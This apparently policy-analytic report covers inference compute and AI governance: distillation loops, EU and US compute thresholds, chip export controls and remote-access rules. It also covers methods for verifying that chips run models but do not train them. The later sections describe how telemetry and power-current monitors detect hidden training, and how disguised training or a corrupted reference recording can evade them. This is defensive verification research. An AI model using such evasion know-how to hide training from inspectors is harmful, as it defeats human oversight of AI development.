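Suppose a model writes 100 answers of equal length and trains on the best 10. Writing a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on one takes 6. Writing all 100 answers therefore takes 200 units of compute and training on 10 takes 60, so inference makes up 77% of the total. If the model trained on every answer, inference would still make up a quarter. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* adds that reinforcement learning is easier to spread over several sites than pre-training because it passes fewer updates between machines.

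Post-training can use very large amounts of compute. Ord cites a report that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on Grok 4, and estimates that post-training took about 10²⁶ FLOP. Ord judges that the model did not improve much as a result, so using compute this way may be inefficient.

Inference can supply data for pre-training too. A laboratory can let a reasoning model work at length on proofs and programs, keep the ones that pass a check, and train a new model on them. If the new model is better, the laboratory can repeat the process. This is called iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification improves a model's answers with extra inference, and distillation trains a model to give answers of that quality without the extra inference.

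DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero is the standard example. It started with an untrained network that estimated which moves were good and who was winning. A search algorithm called the network thousands of times to look ahead and found better moves than the network could choose alone. After 25,000 games, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the results of the games. DeepMind then repeated the cycle with the improved network.

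Within 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero could win 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 cycles, it reached a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best humans. The final network still rated 3,055 without any search, about the level of a professional, because training had moved much of the benefit of search into the weights.

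It's far from clear that language models can improve in the same way, because most questions have no result as clear as the winner of a Go game. Ord noted in October 2025 that no laboratory had visibly succeeded with the method. Ruiloba Portilla finds the conditions for it increasingly favourable. Models shrink by about 40% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, and the cost of running one broad set of tests falls about 73-fold a year. But developers would want small, cheap models anyway to serve customers, so these trends are weak evidence of whether anyone is running such a loop.

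If a laboratory did run one, outsiders would have trouble seeing the result. The laboratory's strongest models might spend months writing training data before any customer used them. Ord warns that the public and policymakers would then know less about the state of the art and would face a more abrupt change when a company released the result.

### What the thresholds count

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

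The threshold was still in force in September 2026, according to Ansari. The EU amended the Act that summer, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the threshold. A review may still change it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

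The Act's threshold counts some inference during development but not inference that serves users, so Ansari is only partly right to call it silent on inference. Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025) that the Act's phrase about cumulative training compute would need a generous reading to capture reasoning models. The European Commission later adopted a fairly generous one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under the guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities before deployment. For example, if a provider generates 100 private samples and trains on 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

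| Use of inference | Does it count towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Writing private training data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Writing answers for reinforcement learning | Yes under the general rule, though the guidelines don't name it |
| Writing training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Failed experiments in making data | No |
| Answering users after release | No |

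For many models, counting this inference doesn't change whether they reach the threshold. Pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To reach the threshold by writing its own training data, the model would have to generate about 290 trillion tokens, nine times as many as it was pre-trained on. The rule matters more for models that are already close to the threshold, or whose developers use a much larger model to write the data.

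The guidelines leave a gap for iterated distillation because they exclude the compute used to train a parent model from which another model learns. A model's total grows with each cycle if a laboratory keeps training it, but if the laboratory starts a new model each time, the earlier models' training appears not to count. Of the compute spent on those earlier models, only the inference that produced the new data would still count, and publishing the data would exclude that too.

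The guidelines are not binding, and the threshold is only a presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It could therefore designate a small model that becomes very capable through long reasoning, but someone would have to notice the model first. Caputo expected the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the AI Office has limited staff and needs a short list of models to examine.

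The EU takes deployment inference into account in how covered models are tested, but not in whether the presumption applies to them. Ord reports that the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary route to complying with the Act, requires developers of the most advanced models to account for inference compute.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its 10²⁶ FLOP threshold includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer, but not inference for users. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it has no route for designating a smaller model by its capabilities, as Ord notes. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, to take effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed that June also had a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, and it covered some smaller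 models distilled from larger ones. None of these thresholds depends on how much inference a user buys.

### Proposed repairs

Pistillo and Villalobos would convert unusually heavy inference into training compute and add it to the total. In their example, a 10²⁴ FLOP model that uses three orders of magnitude more inference than normal counts as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. Deciding what counts as extra is difficult. They set the normal amount for such a model at about 10¹¹ FLOP per request, but the model would have around 90 billion parameters, so 10¹¹ FLOP is not quite enough to generate one token. An ordinary 1,000-token answer would be three orders of magnitude above normal, and every chatbot built on the model would cross the EU threshold.

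Ord identifies a problem that would remain even if a better baseline fixed the arithmetic. A training threshold classifies a model once, but a threshold that includes inference would classify each way of using it, so the same weights could be exempt in one use and covered in another. Regulators would also have to monitor many more models. Pistillo and Villalobos count hundreds above 10²³ FLOP.

Ord suggests a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. This is easier to apply because it still depends only on how the developer trained the model. The tenfold reduction from the EU's 10²⁵ threshold is also reasonable, since Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that training a model to reason improved its results on certain benchmarks about as much as using 10 times the training compute. A 10²⁴ threshold would cover DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V4-Flash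 and gpt-oss-120b, but not gpt-oss-20b.

Ord objects that it would blur a clear line. That now seems unlikely, because so many new language models are trained to reason that the special case would become the general rule, and the EU would in effect have a 10²⁴ FLOP threshold. At the end of 2024, fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP and fewer than 40 above 10²⁴, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. That increase was manageable then, but the numbers have surely grown.

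Testing models' capabilities with a generous inference budget addresses the problem more directly. Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can select for one call, and test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. A test at a small fixed budget can be badly misleading, since small models with extended reasoning can outperform models 14 times larger at standard settings. Caparelli Piochi also proposes that providers keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses, although the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

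A budget per call is too narrow for agents, however. Caparelli Piochi notes that one agent task can involve hundreds of calls, so a low limit on each call may still allow a huge total. A budget per task would be more useful. Open-weight models have no maximum budget, because whoever runs them decides when to stop. For these, the best a developer can do is test at several budgets and report whether the scores are still rising at the highest one, which would mean the test hasn't found the model's limit.

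Capability tests also leave open which developers must run them. Rules that apply to whole companies could settle this. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed such rules in 2025, and Ord sees them as a possible response to models that improve out of public view. A regulator could, for instance, select companies by their total spending on AI research and require them to disclose their strongest internal models and their plans for the next ones. It would not need to decide which model each FLOP belonged to. Total spending is a suitable measure because final training runs account for a minority of laboratories' research compute. Using it would also close the gap in the EU's guidelines, because starting a new model wouldn't change whether a company was covered.

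Company rules are the best of these fixes for inference during training, and tests at high inference budgets are the best for inference at deployment. A regulator could use both and keep the training threshold as a simple first filter. But all three act on developers before or around release, so they don't limit a person with a private server who runs a downloaded model on one problem for six days.

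## Do chip export controls limit inference?

US export controls limit how much inference Chinese companies can run, mainly by limiting how many good chips they can get. They are much less effective at targeting the chips that are good for inference. The Commerce Department has decided which chips to restrict mostly by their arithmetic speed, while decode, the phase in which a model writes its answer, depends mostly on memory bandwidth. For more than a year, this let Nvidia sell China a chip that was far slower than the H100 at arithmetic but somewhat faster at decode.

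### How the rules select chips

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number processed. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. It stops a manufacturer from evading the TPP limit by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones.

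*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) lists the current categories:

- 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92.
- 3A090.b covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to 5.92.
- 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an accelerator, if it delivers more than 2 GB per second per square millimetre.

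The HBM limit applies to memory sold separately. It hinders Chinese companies that build their own accelerators, but it doesn't cap the memory bandwidth of a finished Nvidia chip.

The first rule, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it had both a high TPP and fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded by slowing the links on the A100 and H100 and selling the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test and added one based on performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls.

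### The H20

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. Nvidia rates the chip at 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, just below 2,400. With a chip area of 814 square millimetres, its performance density is 2.9, just below 3.2. The limits did not cover memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 more and faster memory than the H100. The last row of the table uses the earlier formula, bandwidth divided by bytes read per token.

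| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | 148 | 989 | 989 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,824 | 15,824 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| Decode ceiling, gpt-oss-120b, one user | 800 tokens/s | 670 tokens/s | 960 tokens/s |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed and 119% of its memory bandwidth. Its larger memory also helps, since eight H20s have 768 GB, enough for DeepSeek-R1, which doesn't fit on eight H100s. In theory, the eight H20s could generate up to 860 tokens per second for one user. *SPAD* (2025), which designs separate chips for the two phases of inference, finds that large arithmetic units add very little to decode speed.

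The cap does slow inference in other ways. Arithmetic speed limits prefill, the stage when the model reads the prompt. DeepSeek-R1 would take at least 6 seconds to read a 100,000-token prompt on eight H20s, compared with about 1 second on eight H200s. The cap also limits batching, because an H20 reaches its maximum arithmetic speed at about 37 simultaneous users, compared with almost 300 for an H100. For a popular service with large batches, an H20 might therefore produce as little as 15% of an H100's output.

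The arithmetic cap therefore makes mass service more expensive but does not affect a single user's decode speed. A regulator worried about one dangerous user would want nearly the opposite, although the cap makes some sense for a regulator worried about a country's total capacity. The cap also does not confine the H20 to inference, since Tencent has trained a language model on H20s.

### From the H20 to the H200

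*The H20 Problem*, by the Washington think tank IFP, warned that Nvidia was about to deliver more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, to ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies. That many H20s equal about 195,000 H100s in arithmetic throughput but 1.55 million in memory bandwidth. IFP recommended an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without changing the published limits.

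In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. The requirement finally restricted bandwidth, the property that made the H20 useful, but it didn't last as a ban. In July, the government said it would grant licences, and in August it agreed to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

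That December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The bandwidth limit is a real change because it covers the memory of a finished chip, but it is loose, allowing almost twice the H100's bandwidth. It allows case-by-case review for the H200 but not for Nvidia's newer B200, which has a bandwidth of 8,000 GB per second, and it doesn't distinguish chips for training from chips for inference.

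The other conditions mostly concern supply and customers:

- Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and control who rents the chips, for inference as well as training.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the policy would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were expected to make that year. But in July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

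By then Beijing was the main obstacle. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland.

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. So at the start of December, American policy allowed China to buy the H200, but Nvidia was not shipping it any new ones.

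AsiaOne also carries Reuters' reports that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. Even at the H20's price of about $12,300, $2.4 billion would buy only about 195,000 chips, and an H200 costs more. Either many of the chips in Hong Kong were not counted in that quarter's sales or the estimate is too high.

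### Could a rule aim at inference directly?

A rule could limit the parts of a chip that determine how fast it runs a model, instead of its peak arithmetic speed. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) studied this by simulating many chip designs that comply with the existing rules and estimating how fast each would run language models. Their best designs were 4% faster at prefill and 27% faster at decode than an existing restricted chip. A manufacturer that wants to sell to China can therefore improve decode much more than prefill under the existing rules.

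Ning and Wentzlaff also tested how well different measures predict a chip's performance. Chips with the same peak arithmetic speed can differ widely in how fast they run a model. Combining peak speed with limits on the architecture made the spread in performance up to 42.4 times narrower. Regulators could use such limits to define gaming chips by a design that is inherently poor at AI. The existing rules depend partly on whether the manufacturer markets a chip for data centres.

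A narrower spread makes a rule's effect more predictable, but it doesn't measure how much the rule would slow inference. A rough calculation for memory bandwidth gives some idea. Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the RTX 5090, reads about 1.8 TB per second. A cap at that level would not affect gaming, and it would lower the maximum decoding speed by 55% from the H20's level, or by 63% from the H200's. It would also slow the many scientific simulations that depend on bandwidth. Buyers could make up for the cap by linking more chips, since each would read a smaller part of the model. Matching the bandwidth of eight H20s would take 18 chips at the capped speed. The cap would raise the cost of fast inference by perhaps a factor of two or three, which would help limit the volume of inference but do almost nothing to stop a particular person from running a particular model.

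### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it. In May 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences to receive advanced chips (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026). But these companies could still rent chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, traces this to the department's 2009 opinion that selling computing capacity over a network is not subject to export rules.

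An interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes much of this route. Its purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that whoever exports or transfers the chips must get a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to or for companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is. The rule also applies if a data centre later changes how it uses the chips. Data centres that already provided this much compute have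 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future chips.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 750 H100s. That is a fairly generous allowance:

- *Inference:* DeepSeek's whole service ran on an average of about 1,800 H800s in February 2025. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so the threshold is about two-fifths of that service.
- *Training:* At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s could pre-train DeepSeek-V4-Flash in a little over three months.

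The threshold is based on how much processing performance a data centre provides, whether the customer uses it for training or inference. Commercial recommenders, presumably systems like those that choose videos for a feed, are an exception. In practice, the rule probably restricts training more, because the count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. A large training run needs its chips to work together, so splitting it between unlinked sites is very hard. A chatbot company can run 700 H100s at each of several unlinked sites and assign each customer to one of them. It could tolerate being unable to shift traffic away from a busy site.

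It is less clear whether the rule covers a Chinese company that buys a model's outputs through an API. The customer never controls the chips, and under the department's older opinions, using hosted software was not an export as long as nobody could download the code. But the rule covers compute provided "to or for" a company, which could describe running a model on its requests. The threshold would exclude most API customers in any case. At the speed SemiAnalysis measured for DeepSeek-R1, 750 H100s generate about 48 billion tokens a day. A customer could buy a lot of text for training its own model and stay far below that, so laboratories that want to prevent this have to rely on checking who their customers are.

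The same rule also tightens control over inference hardware by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies. But it removes a January 2025 control on exporting model weights, which the Trump administration never enforced.

### The effect on Chinese laboratories

Renting servers abroad had become a major source of compute for Chinese companies. *中国AI大迁徙* ("China's great AI migration"; Huxiu, 2026) reports an estimate that they could remotely use the equivalent of about a million H100s, three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia. In March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 80 TB of data on 60 hard drives to use about 300 rented servers. Later, companies connected over the network instead of carrying drives. In the Malaysian state of Johor, the power load of data-centre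 equipment grew from 10 megawatts in 2021 to 900 in 2025.

The new rule has already disrupted some of this. Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, reportedly gave up a $150 million lease of Nvidia B300s in Indonesia, and lenders froze loans for some projects in Southeast Asia. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That forecast comes from unnamed sources, and the 750-H100 allowance and the possibility of licences make a total loss less likely.

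Chinese companies were short of inference capacity even before the rule. Huxiu reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers after releasing its K3 model because it lacked compute. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao passed 200 million daily users. Across the industry, demand for inference was taking chips away from training, which delayed flagship models and raised API prices. This is the best evidence that limits on inference and limits on training are hard to separate. When a laboratory uses one pool of chips for both customers and research, losing capacity for either hurts both.

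DeepSeek is better protected because it has kept its training in China. Huxiu reports that it post-trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro on a cluster of about 1,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips. Post-training involves a lot of inference, so this also suggests that Huawei's chips can run a very large model at a useful scale. It doesn't show whether China can make enough of them. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from the US government and their American competitors, who are trying to stop them from training on American models' outputs.

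### Checking where a chip is

Controls on shipments only work if the chips stay where the seller sent them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. It also cites an estimate that more than a million deliberately weakened Nvidia chips reached China through grey markets. The second figure probably isn't a count of smuggled chips, because Nvidia could legally sell such chips to China for much of the period.

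One remedy is to have the chip prove its location. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows at most 100 km between the server and the chip. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 km, which rules out China. A slow reply proves much less, since the chip could be far away or nearby on a bad connection.

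Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such features. According to CSIS, the bill would require chips in categories 3A090 and 4A090 to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and these could include periodic location checks. In early December 2026, Congress was weighing stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

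Location checks would help most against diversion of large numbers of new chips. They wouldn't have affected the H20, whose TPP and density fall outside category 3A090. They also don't prevent remote rental, because a chip in Johor reports the same correct location whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. A server running a downloaded model can also work offline, in which case the regulator learns only that its chips have stopped responding to checks. Unless the chips disable themselves after a missed check, their owner can keep using them for inference indefinitely.

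### Is limiting inference capacity worth it?

The case for limits has become stronger as models do more work on their own. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that agents need inference continuously, and that a country with more capacity can run more automated researchers in parallel and explore more ideas. SemiAnalysis' figures imply that one H100 can run about 16 copies of DeepSeek-R1 at 45 tokens per second each. If an H200 could run only as many, 10,000 of them would support 160,000 agents, and the million that American policy allowed would support 16 million. Research wouldn't speed up in proportion, because the experiments that agents propose also need compute, but it would be surprising if a hundred times as many agents made little difference.

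Military use is a weaker argument for this kind of control. Morrison Foerster says US policy aims to limit the compute Chinese companies have to develop and deploy frontier models for military and civilian purposes. An army would need a lot of inference to analyse every satellite image or run thousands of drones, but it would need only a few servers for a model that helps a few hundred planners, and the Chinese government can surely find those.

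One objection to limits is that China will make its own chips. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Jensen Huang argued for years as Nvidia's chief executive that conceding the Chinese market would harm the United States. The lost sales amount to $2.4 billion in one quarter, even with Beijing holding back imports. Restrictions also give Chinese companies a reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips, after which they have less reason to return to Nvidia.

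Beijing's own restrictions on the H200 complicate this objection. It imposed them when the United States was willing to sell the chip, which suggests that it would have supported domestic chips even without American controls. Selling China more chips may therefore greatly relieve its present shortage while doing little to slow Huawei. The Institute for Security and Technology cites an estimate that the H200 policy would have more than tripled China's supply of high-end chips for the year. As long as China's factories are that far behind, export controls can substantially reduce how much inference its companies run, even when the rules are based on the wrong property of the chip. The effect will shrink as Chinese production grows, and how soon that happens probably depends more on the limits on HBM and chipmaking equipment than on any threshold for Nvidia's products.

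## Can chips be allowed to run models but not to train them?

Export controls affect who gets a chip. Another approach lets owners keep their chips and run existing models on them, but not train large new ones. Ordinary accelerators can do both, so someone has to enforce the restriction. Researchers have tested two methods. One recognises training from a chip's power use and other readings. The other makes the links between servers too slow for a large training run. Both did well in small tests using at most eight GPUs at once. But a large deployer's normal traffic could look much more like training than the researchers assumed.

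### Why a treaty would permit inference

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China. It would stop AI from becoming more capable until researchers know how to make superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks, safe. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence built with anything like today's methods an extinction risk. Their draft has four main limits on computing:

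- It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- It bans further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP.
- Inspectors must approve any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and may monitor it.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility, where inspectors can check how the owner uses it.

The ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would rule out training another model like DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but companies could go on running the existing one.

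Scher and colleagues would permit inference partly to encourage countries to join, since members could keep using their chips under supervision, although the surest way to prevent training is to destroy the chips or switch them off. They also judged that, as of August 2025, running existing models did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement is weaker now that models do more of the research themselves. They accept that once a model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, a treaty would have to control inference too, by more invasive means.

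If the chips stay in place, inspectors would have little time to react. At 40% of peak speed, a data centre with 100,000 H100s performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. If its owner switched it from serving customers to training, the run would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours. Inspectors therefore need either a very fast alarm or a physical obstacle that takes time to remove.

The draft also allows inspectors to restrict a chip's arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth or numerical precision. Tencent's use of H20s for training suggests that slower arithmetic isn't enough to prevent training. If no method gives enough assurance, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off.

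### Recognising training from a chip's readings

Each training step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and an update to the weights. This repeated sequence produces a regular pattern in the chip's power use, memory use and data traffic.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) looked for that rhythm in nine readings that recent Nvidia GPUs already provide. The readings cover power draw, temperature, clock speeds, processor and memory activity, the amount of memory in use, and the amount of data moving in and out. None of them reveals the model's weights or its users' text. Rahman, like Scher, works at MIRI.

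They recorded the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference runs and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. A random forest, an algorithm that combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, then classified each 30-second stretch as training or not. It was right 98.2% of the time, catching 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of everything else.

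The pattern over time was essential for distinguishing training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari also ran 286 kinds of non-training work on an H100 and compared each one's ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic with that of training. For 35% of them, the ratio fell within the training range. Prefill, which resembles training, was a common example. A meter that showed only how hard the chip was working would often be too limited to distinguish training from other work.

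A regulator would not need a new classifier for every kind of Nvidia chip. When Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on eight of their nine GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it identified ordinary workloads with more than 99% accuracy. It did much worse when they trained it on only one GPU model, especially if that model was a consumer card and they tested it on a data-centre chip.

The nine readings reach the regulator through software that the chip's owner controls. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that software by clamping a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and sampling changes in the current about 10 million times per second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work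 with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in current during the weight update, probably because memory bandwidth limits that step and leaves the arithmetic units with little to do.

The inference in this test was all prefill, with no decoding. Prefill is probably harder to tell from training, but a chatbot also spends much of its time decoding, so the 97% doesn't describe a real service. Further doubt comes from a later test in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), which applied Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers to recordings of a different model on the same type of GPU. One flagged 2.4% of the prefill as training. The other, which Gargiulo and Kulp had also trained on examples of disguised training, flagged all of it.

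Training that an operator deliberately disguises is harder to detect, but in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests it also ran 28% to 69% slower. Rahman and Tajdari measured a classifier's accuracy on 20 families of disguise, leaving each family out of the training data before testing on it. Mean accuracy was 95.2% for disguises that an outsider might design, and fell to 92.2% when they included attacks designed with knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. Accuracy was below 90% for five families, and as low as 43% for one of them. But it was at least 99.6% for all four families that spread training over several GPUs, which is encouraging because a very large training run has to use many GPUs.

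### What an alarm is worth

A classifier with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms if training is rare. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs and 100 of them are training. Using Rahman and Tajdari's rates:

- The classifier flags 98.9% of the 100 training jobs, or about 99.
- It also flags 3.06% of the other 9,900 jobs, or about 303.
- Of the 402 alarms, 99 are right, which is about a quarter.

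Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4% of alarms were right in their data, where 62% of runs were training. If only one job in 1,000 is training, about 3% of alarms are right.

Repeated checks could help. Requiring two alarms in a row would raise the share of correct alarms from a quarter to about 91% if errors were independent, but they probably aren't. A service whose prefill resembles training will resemble it in every check, and a disguise that works on one chip will probably work on the next. A regulator can also raise the confidence the classifier needs to raise an alarm, but it will then miss more training.

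Even when an alarm correctly detects training, that training may be legal. Scher and colleagues' draft allows runs below 10²² FLOP without approval, an amount of computation that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform. To find out whether a run exceeds a limit, inspectors would have to add up the training computation on every chip involved over the whole run. At a company that both does research and serves customers, training would be common, and it would be harder to measure than to detect. Workload recognition is better suited to facilities whose owners declare that they do no training.

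For such facilities, Kimpson tests a monitor that learns what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm when the GPU's current no longer matches, rather than looking for training itself. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 that was idling, running a small model or training one. The monitor learned only from recordings of idling, prefill and decode. In a day of testing, it detected all 188 periods of hidden training, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

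That false-alarm rate would be too high for a large facility. At one alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 1,100 alarms an hour. The rate for busy chips is very uncertain because the GPU was busy for only half an hour of the 8.8 hours. Kimpson saw no false alarms in that half-hour, which is consistent with a rate of anywhere from zero to about six an hour.

An alarm from this monitor means only that the GPU is doing something undeclared, which may not be training. The monitor was in alarm almost all the time when the GPU did undeclared non-AI work. Inspectors would therefore need a reference recording of everything the owner might legitimately run, which could be a lot for a cloud company with hundreds of models. They would also need to record over several days, because when Kimpson used a few minutes of decoding from one day as the reference, the monitor flagged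 29% of the decoding from other days.

The most serious weakness is that the reference can be corrupted. If undeclared training gets into it, the monitor can accept similar training later without raising an alarm. Leaving out a type of declared work is less serious, because the monitor then raises constant alarms and inspectors notice the mistake. Kimpson compares the problem to checking nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is proving that the template is genuine. Inspectors would have to witness the recordings and regularly run known training to see whether the monitor reacts. The test used one GPU and a model with only 168 million parameters, so it is early evidence, not proof that the method works in a data centre.

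### Making the links too slow for training

A limit on traffic doesn't require anyone to recognise a pattern. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) traces the idea to *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the think tank RAND that called it a "fixed set". A fixed set is a small group of chips that have fast links to one another but can't easily be connected to other chips. The RAND paper looked for technical features that could exempt chips from export categories such as 3A090. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a US policy proposal from 2025, also lists fixed sets as a possible way to make chips less useful in restricted countries or for prohibited purposes.

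O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest encrypting the links between chips. This could show which chips are connected and, if the law required it, limit how many can be connected together. The owner could still run models and do smaller-scale training.

The idea works because a large training run trains many copies of the model at once, each on different data. After each step, the copies have to combine their gradients, the corrections each has calculated for every weight. Copies that only serve users don't need to exchange anything with each other. They take in prompts and send out answers, and this text is tiny compared with gradients.

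Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1:

- *Training:* 671 billion gradients at two bytes each come to 1.34 TB. Each group of servers sends and receives that much at every step, or about 2.7 TB in total. If a step takes 10 seconds, the traffic is about 270 GB per second, which they round to 10¹¹ bytes per second.
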